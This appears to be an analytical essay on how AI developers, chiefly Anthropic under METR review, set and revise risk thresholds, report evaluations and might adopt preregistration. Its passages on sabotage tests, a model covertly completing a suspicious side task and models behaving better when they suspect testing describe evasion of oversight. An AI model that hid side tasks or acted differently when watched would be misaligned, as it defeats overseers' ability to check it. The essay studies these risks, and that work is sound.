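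Developers have to replace tests once models saturate them. A developer that is open about the change publishes the old test's score, explains why it is no longer conclusive and says what replaces the test. Anthropic has not always done this. In its 2025 reporting on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said it considered its LAB-Bench biology questions saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a capability. A few months later, it reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on LAB-Bench and didn't mention its earlier statement.

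### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this approach with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. At the same time, it added a threshold for AI research, which it split into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

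| Date and model | Evidence | Threshold | Result | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | Hard programming tasks | Average above 50% | 40% | Entry-level threshold not crossed |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Hard programming tasks | Average above 50% | 47% | Very low risk |
| | AI research tasks | 0.6 | 0.613 | |
| | Survey of 16 employees | Over 50% chance that it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | Nobody agreed, by Anthropic's count | |
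| August 2026, internal "Model 2" | Past problems at Anthropic (CoBench) | 85% | 62.8% | Low risk, threshold not met |
| | Pace of AI progress | Double | Less than double | |
| November 2026, future models | Expected pace of AI progress | Double | Expected to double | Threshold met |

Anthropic's 2025 argument for Claude Opus 4 relied heavily on tests with numerical thresholds. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic expected future models to approach the threshold and committed to writing sabotage risk reports for them, according to a statement quoted in SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026).

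Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February discloses that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of AI research tasks. The designer of the tasks had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The model also came close to the maximum score on most of a second set. Anthropic's conclusion then depended mainly on a staff survey, along with a low-confidence estimate that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

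Anthropic raised the threshold in the same month. Under the policy it adopted on February 24, a model reached the threshold only if it could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic has since defined this as replacing all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation. So Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold just as it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached it. The higher threshold may be better, since a model that can do a junior researcher's job won't necessarily transform the field. But a lower threshold gives earlier warning. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it sets none.

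### Sixteen employees

The February survey asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, describes much that this summary left out. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported in its system card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with respondents whose answers implied low risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. The number of "unlikely" answers therefore rose from 11 to 15, with one answer missing.

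The survey also had no answer that meant "very unlikely". The lowest option covered any chance below 50%, so all 16 people would still have chosen it if they had each thought the chance was 40%. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also thought the wording might have nudged staff toward low answers, because one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately.

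The choice of respondents may also have mattered. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on heavy users of its models, but this time it deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles. Their median estimate was that the model had raised their productivity by 100%, which Anthropic described as more modest than the earlier results. A broad sample is better for estimating the typical benefit, but heavy users are probably more informative for a rule-out claim because they know best what the model can be made to do.

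METR's more basic objection was that a model might accelerate research dramatically without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Ruling out full automation therefore didn't rule out the danger that Anthropic had described. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the Risk Report.

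METR wrote two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report in response. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and both versions on April 27. The original covers the Risk Report as METR received it. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will disclose the missing answer and add that the survey asked only about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, so it omits those two complaints and keeps the rest. Both errors were small, and each had made the survey look more reassuring than it was. METR recommends reading the original version.

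METR quotes Anthropic's reply about the missing answer, which was that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact sensitive information, but did neither.

### From tasks to the pace of progress

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Claude Mythos Preview, and this time also published examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic's clearest tests had saturated by August, according to The Next Web. An article on the investment site Webull adds that this made Anthropic less confident in its assessment.

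The August Risk Report introduced CoBench, which measures how many past problems inside Anthropic a model can trace to their cause. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the internal Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which lowers every capable model's score. If, for example, it removed a third of the problems and Model 2 could solve all the removed ones, a score of 62.8% on the rest would correspond to 75% on the full set. The comparison is fair if Anthropic chose the 85% mark for the reduced set, because that mark would correspond to 90% on the full set. Either way, the mark is a judgement about what a score means, as the 0.6 was in February.

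Mowshowitz also writes that a substantial number of engineers were starting to say that AI could replace junior employees within several months. Such answers would have counted directly against Anthropic's conclusion in February, but no longer did by August, because the threshold now concerned the whole research staff.

The other half of the threshold is about the pace of progress. Anthropic defines a doubling as making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain. In August, Anthropic estimated that the pace had increased by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. In the example above, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold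 instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be sure whether the pace has doubled.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, the date the August report covers. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view.

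Anthropic had revised the definition on July 8, one week before that date. Under the revision, the threshold is not met if AI makes progress far faster than it would be without AI but the overall pace stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. Anthropic's reason was that the trend might continue instead of accelerating. The change made the threshold harder to meet, and the timing is awkward, but Anthropic published the change with its reason. Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion in August without the revision because, according to Webull, it didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

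Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released after the August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low and said the model's contribution to acceleration was in line with current trends. On November 2, it warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic.

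On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in an amended share prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

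The November statement did not require a new rule, because the July policy already covered a doubling that Anthropic observes *or expects*. Counting expectations makes sense because, as Zinner explains, the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it. The conclusion also went against a developer's usual interest in reporting low risk. However, a prospectus is an unusual place to report risk, since companies have legal reasons to warn investors and fast progress may also make the shares more attractive.

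The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The practical effect is also unclear. A model that crosses this threshold can trigger the policy's requirement for full outside review, but Anthropic based its determination on models it had not yet released or named, and said it was still evaluating the implications. Anthropic expects something close to the dramatic acceleration before full automation that METR had warned about in its review of the February report.

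### Claims with no decision rule

Readers can trace Anthropic's revisions because it published its thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave readers less information about theirs in 2025. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "High" risk threshold. It did not say what test results would put a model over that threshold. Its o3 model matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI considered the fourth close to saturation. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that o3 was already over the threshold.

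Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities because the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon. The company published the model's results on six multiple-choice tests, but no human scores for comparison. It uses early-warning thresholds, which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous, but did not state what scores would reach them.

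A large correction is hard to interpret without a decision rule. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The company deserves credit for publishing the less reassuring figure, but readers could not tell whether either score was near the level that would have changed its conclusion.

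A developer with no decision rule can decide what its results mean after seeing them without contradicting an earlier commitment. A missing rule is therefore harder to criticise than a changed one, even though it leaves the developer more freedom. Publishing a risk level doesn't solve this problem by itself. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity in 2026, but to check that it applies its levels consistently, readers would also need to know which results would have kept the model one level lower.

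### Are early thresholds bound to be wrong?

Developers argue that nobody can write a good threshold for a capability before understanding it, and Anthropic's record partly supports this. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. By October 2024, Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, didn't warrant the stricter safeguards, so it made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. In 2026, it wrote that the AI research threshold had also "proven difficult to operationalize".

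That argument is less convincing for Anthropic's threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and said that this better matched the threat it was concerned about. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced threat actors. In August, it concluded that its models might provide significant uplift but did not meet the threshold. Anthropic disclosed both the change and the finding, but its models apparently would have met the threshold under the old wording.

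Mowshowitz thinks developers should honour a threshold even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to excuse the crossing. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since a rule that nobody could loosen would have to be lenient from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending result. He also credits Anthropic and OpenAI with what seem to have been good decisions so far about which models to release.

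The developers are right that thresholds will need revision, but it doesn't follow that the best time to revise one is when a model is about to cross it. Suppose half of a company's early thresholds are too strict and half are too lax. Models will reach the strict ones first, so the company will reconsider those and loosen them. It will have little reason to revisit the lax ones until a model reaches them, which may be too late. The thresholds as a whole would then become too lenient, even though every revision could be correct.

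Anthropic took a step against this in March 2025, when it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A fixed schedule would work better, because a safeguard upgrade usually comes when a model is already near a threshold. If a developer must change a threshold then, it can judge the model under the old and new wording and publish both results. For the weapons threshold in August, Anthropic would have told readers whether the models met the wording it had used until May.

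## What comparisons with fuller evidence have found

Anyone can check whether a published report omits details such as the number of runs behind a score. Finding out whether the developer selected the score is much harder, because that requires seeing the results it left out. Suppose three developers each publish a score of 42% without giving the number of runs. One did a single run, one averaged five, and one did five and published the lowest. Only the last one selected its result, but readers can't tell which developer that was.

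Researchers have counted omissions in a few reports. Evidence about selection comes mostly from METR, which has compared several of Anthropic's reports with material the company did not publish.

### Three reports against a checklist

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three documents from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological risks. The documents covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts independently rated each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object before finalising the ratings. The researchers had helped to write the checklist, and they acknowledge that reasonable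 people could disagree with some of their ratings.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic did so for at most 11 of 23 criteria on any test, and Google for at most 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by some company on some test, so the developers could have closed many of the gaps by copying one another.

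No company satisfied the other seven. None described its elicitation in full, so readers couldn't judge how close the scores came to what the models could do. None published an example question. For instance, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether a good score required planning or only remembering facts. No company stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine them into a verdict.

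All three companies used a version of the same virology test. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but it was also the only one to leave out the scores of human experts.

Reed and colleagues supplied the missing comparison, using human scores that other researchers had published. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of Google's six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favors the model on the virology test, because the experts took a harder version. It also doesn't refute Google's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous biological capabilities, since answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a weapon. But with the comparison, readers would have seen that the tests gave that conclusion little support.

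A second gap concerned o3. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio, which created the test, later required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI didn't pass it over to get this result, though a reader who saw only the two sets of scores might easily have suspected that it did.

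The three companies were among the most open at the time. Other developers had published no report on their leading models, or too little to compare, so the typical developer's reporting was probably worse. The companies also wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. Their comparison covers only benchmarks, not trials with people or tests of misbehaviour.

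### What Anthropic showed METR in private

In August 2025, METR started its official review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, an internal team's critique, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

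METR's findings were mostly favourable. It agreed that the risk was low and considered the evidence clear and reasonably complete. Anthropic had marked each redaction in place in the public version. It had redacted material to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR thought these reasons justified the redactions. Only two sets of redacted details mattered to METR's assessment: how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about them to the public version.

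METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct an error before publication. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the final version.

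METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It interviewed one employee to verify them and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of computing power. A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. A review on these terms would not reliably catch a developer that tried to game it, because the developer supplies nearly all the evidence.

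The next sabotage review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. It reports that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and gave METR the five passages it had redacted, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found all five redactions acceptable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

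Anthropic's answers to METR's questions mattered more than the redacted passages. In one test, Opus 4.6 had been much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention, which Anthropic had called concerning. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than the published score, which means the score probably overstated the risk. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

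Other private information was less reassuring. Anthropic had argued in the report that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make dangerous goals very unlikely. After learning privately how the scale and training had changed, and looking at its own test results, METR concluded that the older model's good behaviour was not strong evidence about the newer one. Anthropic had also scanned its training tasks for any that might reward seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but also shared further scans and a basic human review of those tasks. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

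METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it shared in these exchanges. Readers of the public report could see where Anthropic had cut five passages, but they could not see that a score was probably wrong or that a scan was incomplete.

METR's review of the misalignment section of the August 2026 Risk Report was much less extensive, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

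Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omissions mattered here, because a reader of the public version alone would have come away with too favourable a view. To Anthropic's credit, it let the reviewers publish these conclusions.

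### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The largest known gap between a public and a private version concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

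The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate. But the company's threshold was a doubling, so readers most needed to know whether Anthropic might already have crossed it. METR thought that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. Anthropic also left out a reassuring detail, which was that it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered by the report was low.

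METR wrote that review as part of a much deeper investigation. Its staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

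Anthropic could not dictate METR's conclusions, but it had the right to redact any non-public information. It redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because competitors would want evidence of what speeds up AI research. METR was free to say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Still, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

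METR's own estimate depended on its analytic choices. In its main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

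METR published the whole range rather than one figure, and also relied on other evidence to conclude that the pace had roughly doubled.

The choice of models can also change the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument no longer held once METR added the unreleased models. Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered this by reanalysing the published scores.

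### Evaluation awareness in the Mythos 5.2 card

In its March review, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on artificial tests of misbehaviour without analysing in depth how evaluation awareness affected the results. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 was similarly criticised in November 2026 because Anthropic had reported how often evaluation awareness occurred but not how it affected the model's behaviour.

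If Anthropic gave only the frequency, the criticism is a serious one, because nobody can work out the effect from that. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests and shows signs of suspecting a test in 20%. Three very different situations would produce these figures:

- Suspicion makes no difference, and 1% is a fair estimate.
- The model behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, but would otherwise misbehave as often as in the remaining tests. All the misbehaviour then comes from 80% of the tests, and the true rate is 1.25%.
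- The model recognises exactly those tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, and the true rate is 21%.

The last case is extreme, but the frequency doesn't rule it out. The frequency may also be an underestimate. METR pointed out in its 2025 review that a model could learn to recognise tests without mentioning this in its reasoning. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its August Risk Report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

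Comparing the model's behaviour in tests where it did and didn't say it suspected a test would help, but it could mislead, because the most contrived scenarios may be the easiest to recognise as tests and may also provoke the most misbehaviour. A developer would learn more by varying how realistic a test is and checking whether the behaviour changes.

If the effect is missing from the card, Anthropic may never have measured it, which would be a gap in the evidence but not selective reporting. It would be selective reporting if Anthropic had measured the effect and withheld an unwelcome result. Critics would need to see Anthropic's internal experiments to know which had happened.

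### Too few cases to estimate a rate

Almost all the evidence from private material concerns one company, which agreed to the reviews. The little that exists about other developers is favourable. Lucas Sato, writing about METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, explained that METR had redacted details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, none of which affected METR's conclusions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. But both statements concern METR's own publications, so they don't reveal what the companies left out of theirs.

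METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk level in all five of its reviews, though in the May 2026 review it did so only because of outside evidence. This agreement is good evidence that Anthropic had not concealed an obvious catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about how Anthropic chose its results, because METR did not check every run against the published scores.

The known discrepancies also do not settle whether omissions favour the developer. By a rough count, private evidence was less reassuring than Anthropic's account in five cases, including the missing survey answer that METR found in May. It was more reassuring in two, the overstated sabotage score and the extra checks on training tasks. If each discrepancy were equally likely to go either way, there would be a 23% chance that at least five of the seven favoured Anthropic. METR was also looking mainly for overconfidence, so it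 was more likely to notice errors in that direction.

Even ideal audits of a handful of reports would leave the rate of selective reporting very uncertain. Suppose auditors with full access examined five reports chosen at random and found no deliberate selection in any of them. At the 95% confidence level, up to 45% of all reports could still contain it. If the auditors caught only half of the cases, the limit would rise to 90%.

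Intent is harder still to establish. Anthropic told METR about faults in its own experiments and allowed criticism it could have blocked, which a company trying to hide every weakness would not do. But Anthropic wrote both versions of the August report, so it knew what the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" left out. It may have wanted to reassure the public, keep the statement short or protect a commercial secret, and the two texts can't show which.

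Researchers could measure outcome switching in the Danish clinical trials because ethics committees already held the protocols. No outside body holds comparable plans for AI risk reports, and reviewers see only what a developer agrees to show them.

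## Fixing the analysis before the results are known

Medical researchers and psychologists have tried to solve this problem with preregistration. Before they collect any data, they record their hypotheses, methods and intended analyses somewhere that fixes the record's date. The central part is the analysis plan, which states what they will run, how they will score it and what they will conclude from the results. In Gelman and Loken's terms, the researchers choose the analysis settings φ before they see the data *y*, so the test keeps its stated error rate. They can still explore the data afterwards, but they have to label those analyses as exploratory.

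A registered report is a stricter version of preregistration. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025). Reviewers judge the question and the methods before any data exist. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. After approval, the researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, and they need the editor's permission.

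### What changed when researchers registered their plans

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication, which meant naming the primary outcome in advance.

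Since every team began registering at about the same time, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show cause. Their best evidence about the mechanism comes from the later trials, 12 of which found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the teams had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials could have reported success, about the same share as before 2000. Switching outcomes could therefore explain the whole drop, though this doesn't show that it did.

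Psychology has a similarly striking gap. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Some registered reports repeat earlier studies, which might make them less likely to find support, but the figure is still only 50% without those repeats, according to the preprint. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from fixing the analysis in advance, because journals had also promised to publish the registered reports whatever they found, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure of.

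Preregistration without that promise has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, excluding registered reports. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower. Two earlier comparisons that included registered reports had found a lower share among preregistered studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). The matched comparison covers only published papers, so preregistered studies that found nothing may be missing from it. Another possible explanation is that many researchers write vague plans or don't follow them.

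Parapsychology offers an unusual check on whether fixing the analysis in advance reduces false positives. If extrasensory perception doesn't exist, only about 5% of tests for it should be significant. *Registered reports* (2019) found that 8.4% of 131 tests in early registered reports were significant, which is close enough to 5% to be chance, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in other papers. In *Study preregistration* (2026), the figures were 16% for preregistered hypotheses and 46.6% for others. The 16% is still too high for chance alone, but it may be inflated, because 15 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had no posted results and those may have been the less exciting ones. Researchers also chose whether to register, so part of both gaps may be because those who did were more careful.

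### When nobody enforces the plan

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each of the 67 articles with the trial's protocol or, if that was unavailable, its registry entry. In 58 of them (87%), the investigators had departed from their planned outcomes without saying so. They correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial.

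A declared change counted as correct reporting, whatever the reason for it. Some of the editors objected that researchers should be free to improve planned outcomes that turn out to be poor. Researchers should have that freedom, and the reporting guidelines already give it to them as long as they disclose the change. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and disclosed that.

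They also wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals published none. One journal replied that readers could compare the documents themselves. This comparison took the researchers between one and seven hours per trial.

The project shows that registration doesn't prevent outcome switching, but it had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration reduces switching. Public registration does let outsiders detect switching, whereas Chan and colleagues needed an ethics committee's files to do so.

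### A template for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro's proposed template adapts preregistration to experiments in which the subject is an AI agent.

| Field | What the researcher commits to or discloses |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, date of access, temperature, random seeds, and limits on tokens, time and retries |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction and example, and any documents the agent can look up |
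| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher has already tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses |
| Main analysis | Primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule. If a model grades the answers, its version and instructions |
| Exclusions | Whether to retry, drop or count refused and malformed answers |
| Robustness checks | Every prompt, model and setting in the comparison, with a promise to report them all |
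| Later stages | Rules for what will change after a pilot, such as using harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90% |
| Sharing | Whether and where the researcher will publish raw outputs, data and code |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun |

The pilot history is the most important field missing from ordinary preregistration. Vaccaro points out that a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before registering one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but the registered prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected result. Some economists argue that there is little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when other versions are so easy to try. That seems right, although the pilot history and the attestation both depend on the researcher's honesty.

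A developer would need to add some fields to the template for a risk report. The template covers how to interpret a result, but the developer must also commit to how it will respond to that result. The plan also needs to set a minimum elicitation effort, because otherwise a low score obtained with little effort would satisfy it.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet, which is hard to arrange with a language model that anyone can query at any time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes waiting for a new model, to make it harder for researchers who label data with language models to keep rewording the prompt until the labels support their hypothesis. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future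 models, and runs the analysis on the first of these to come out.

The researchers tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, when AI could have written practically none of them. In the other, models looked at 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. They ran 20 models from four companies with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

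A combination that hacked one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol, registering the study on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Only one of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model also hacked Grok.

Most of the successful hacks on the diaries seem to have been luck. Across all the usable results, 24% of combinations reached the 53% mark, and 27% of successful hacks carried over to the next model, so success on one model barely raised the odds of success on the next. Rerunning the same model on fresh diaries might have exposed the lucky hacks just as well as switching models. With the reviews, 26% of hacks carried over against a base rate of 12%, so some of those prompts probably did have a lasting effect.

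The protocol didn't make real effects harder to find. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a repeat with the same model did. The average wait for a new model would have been about two weeks. One of the main limits is that each task had only two possible answers and 100 items. The other is that protection was weaker, though still at least 50%, when the researchers considered only one company's models.

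A developer can't apply this protocol directly, because a risk report is about particular models and results from the next model can't replace theirs. The developer could still register a plan for its next model before that model exists. But Thomas and colleagues count it as a success when a prompt stops working on a new model, which would be a fault in a test meant to support a rule-out claim. A prompt that got the best performance from the old model may work badly on the new one and make its score too low, so the plan has to allow for fresh elicitation.

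### A one-page plan for a hacking test

The hypothetical plan below tests whether a model can break into software that an attacker can copy and attack offline. Such an attacker can retry, so the plan uses pass@10.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The release candidate and a helpful-only version of it. If the company trains the model further, it repeats the test |
| Tasks | 60 private challenges, 15 in each of four categories, each with a reference solution that passes the grader. An outside evaluator holds them until the test begins |
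| Attempts and *k* | 20 attempts per task for each version, scored as pass@10 with the standard estimator |
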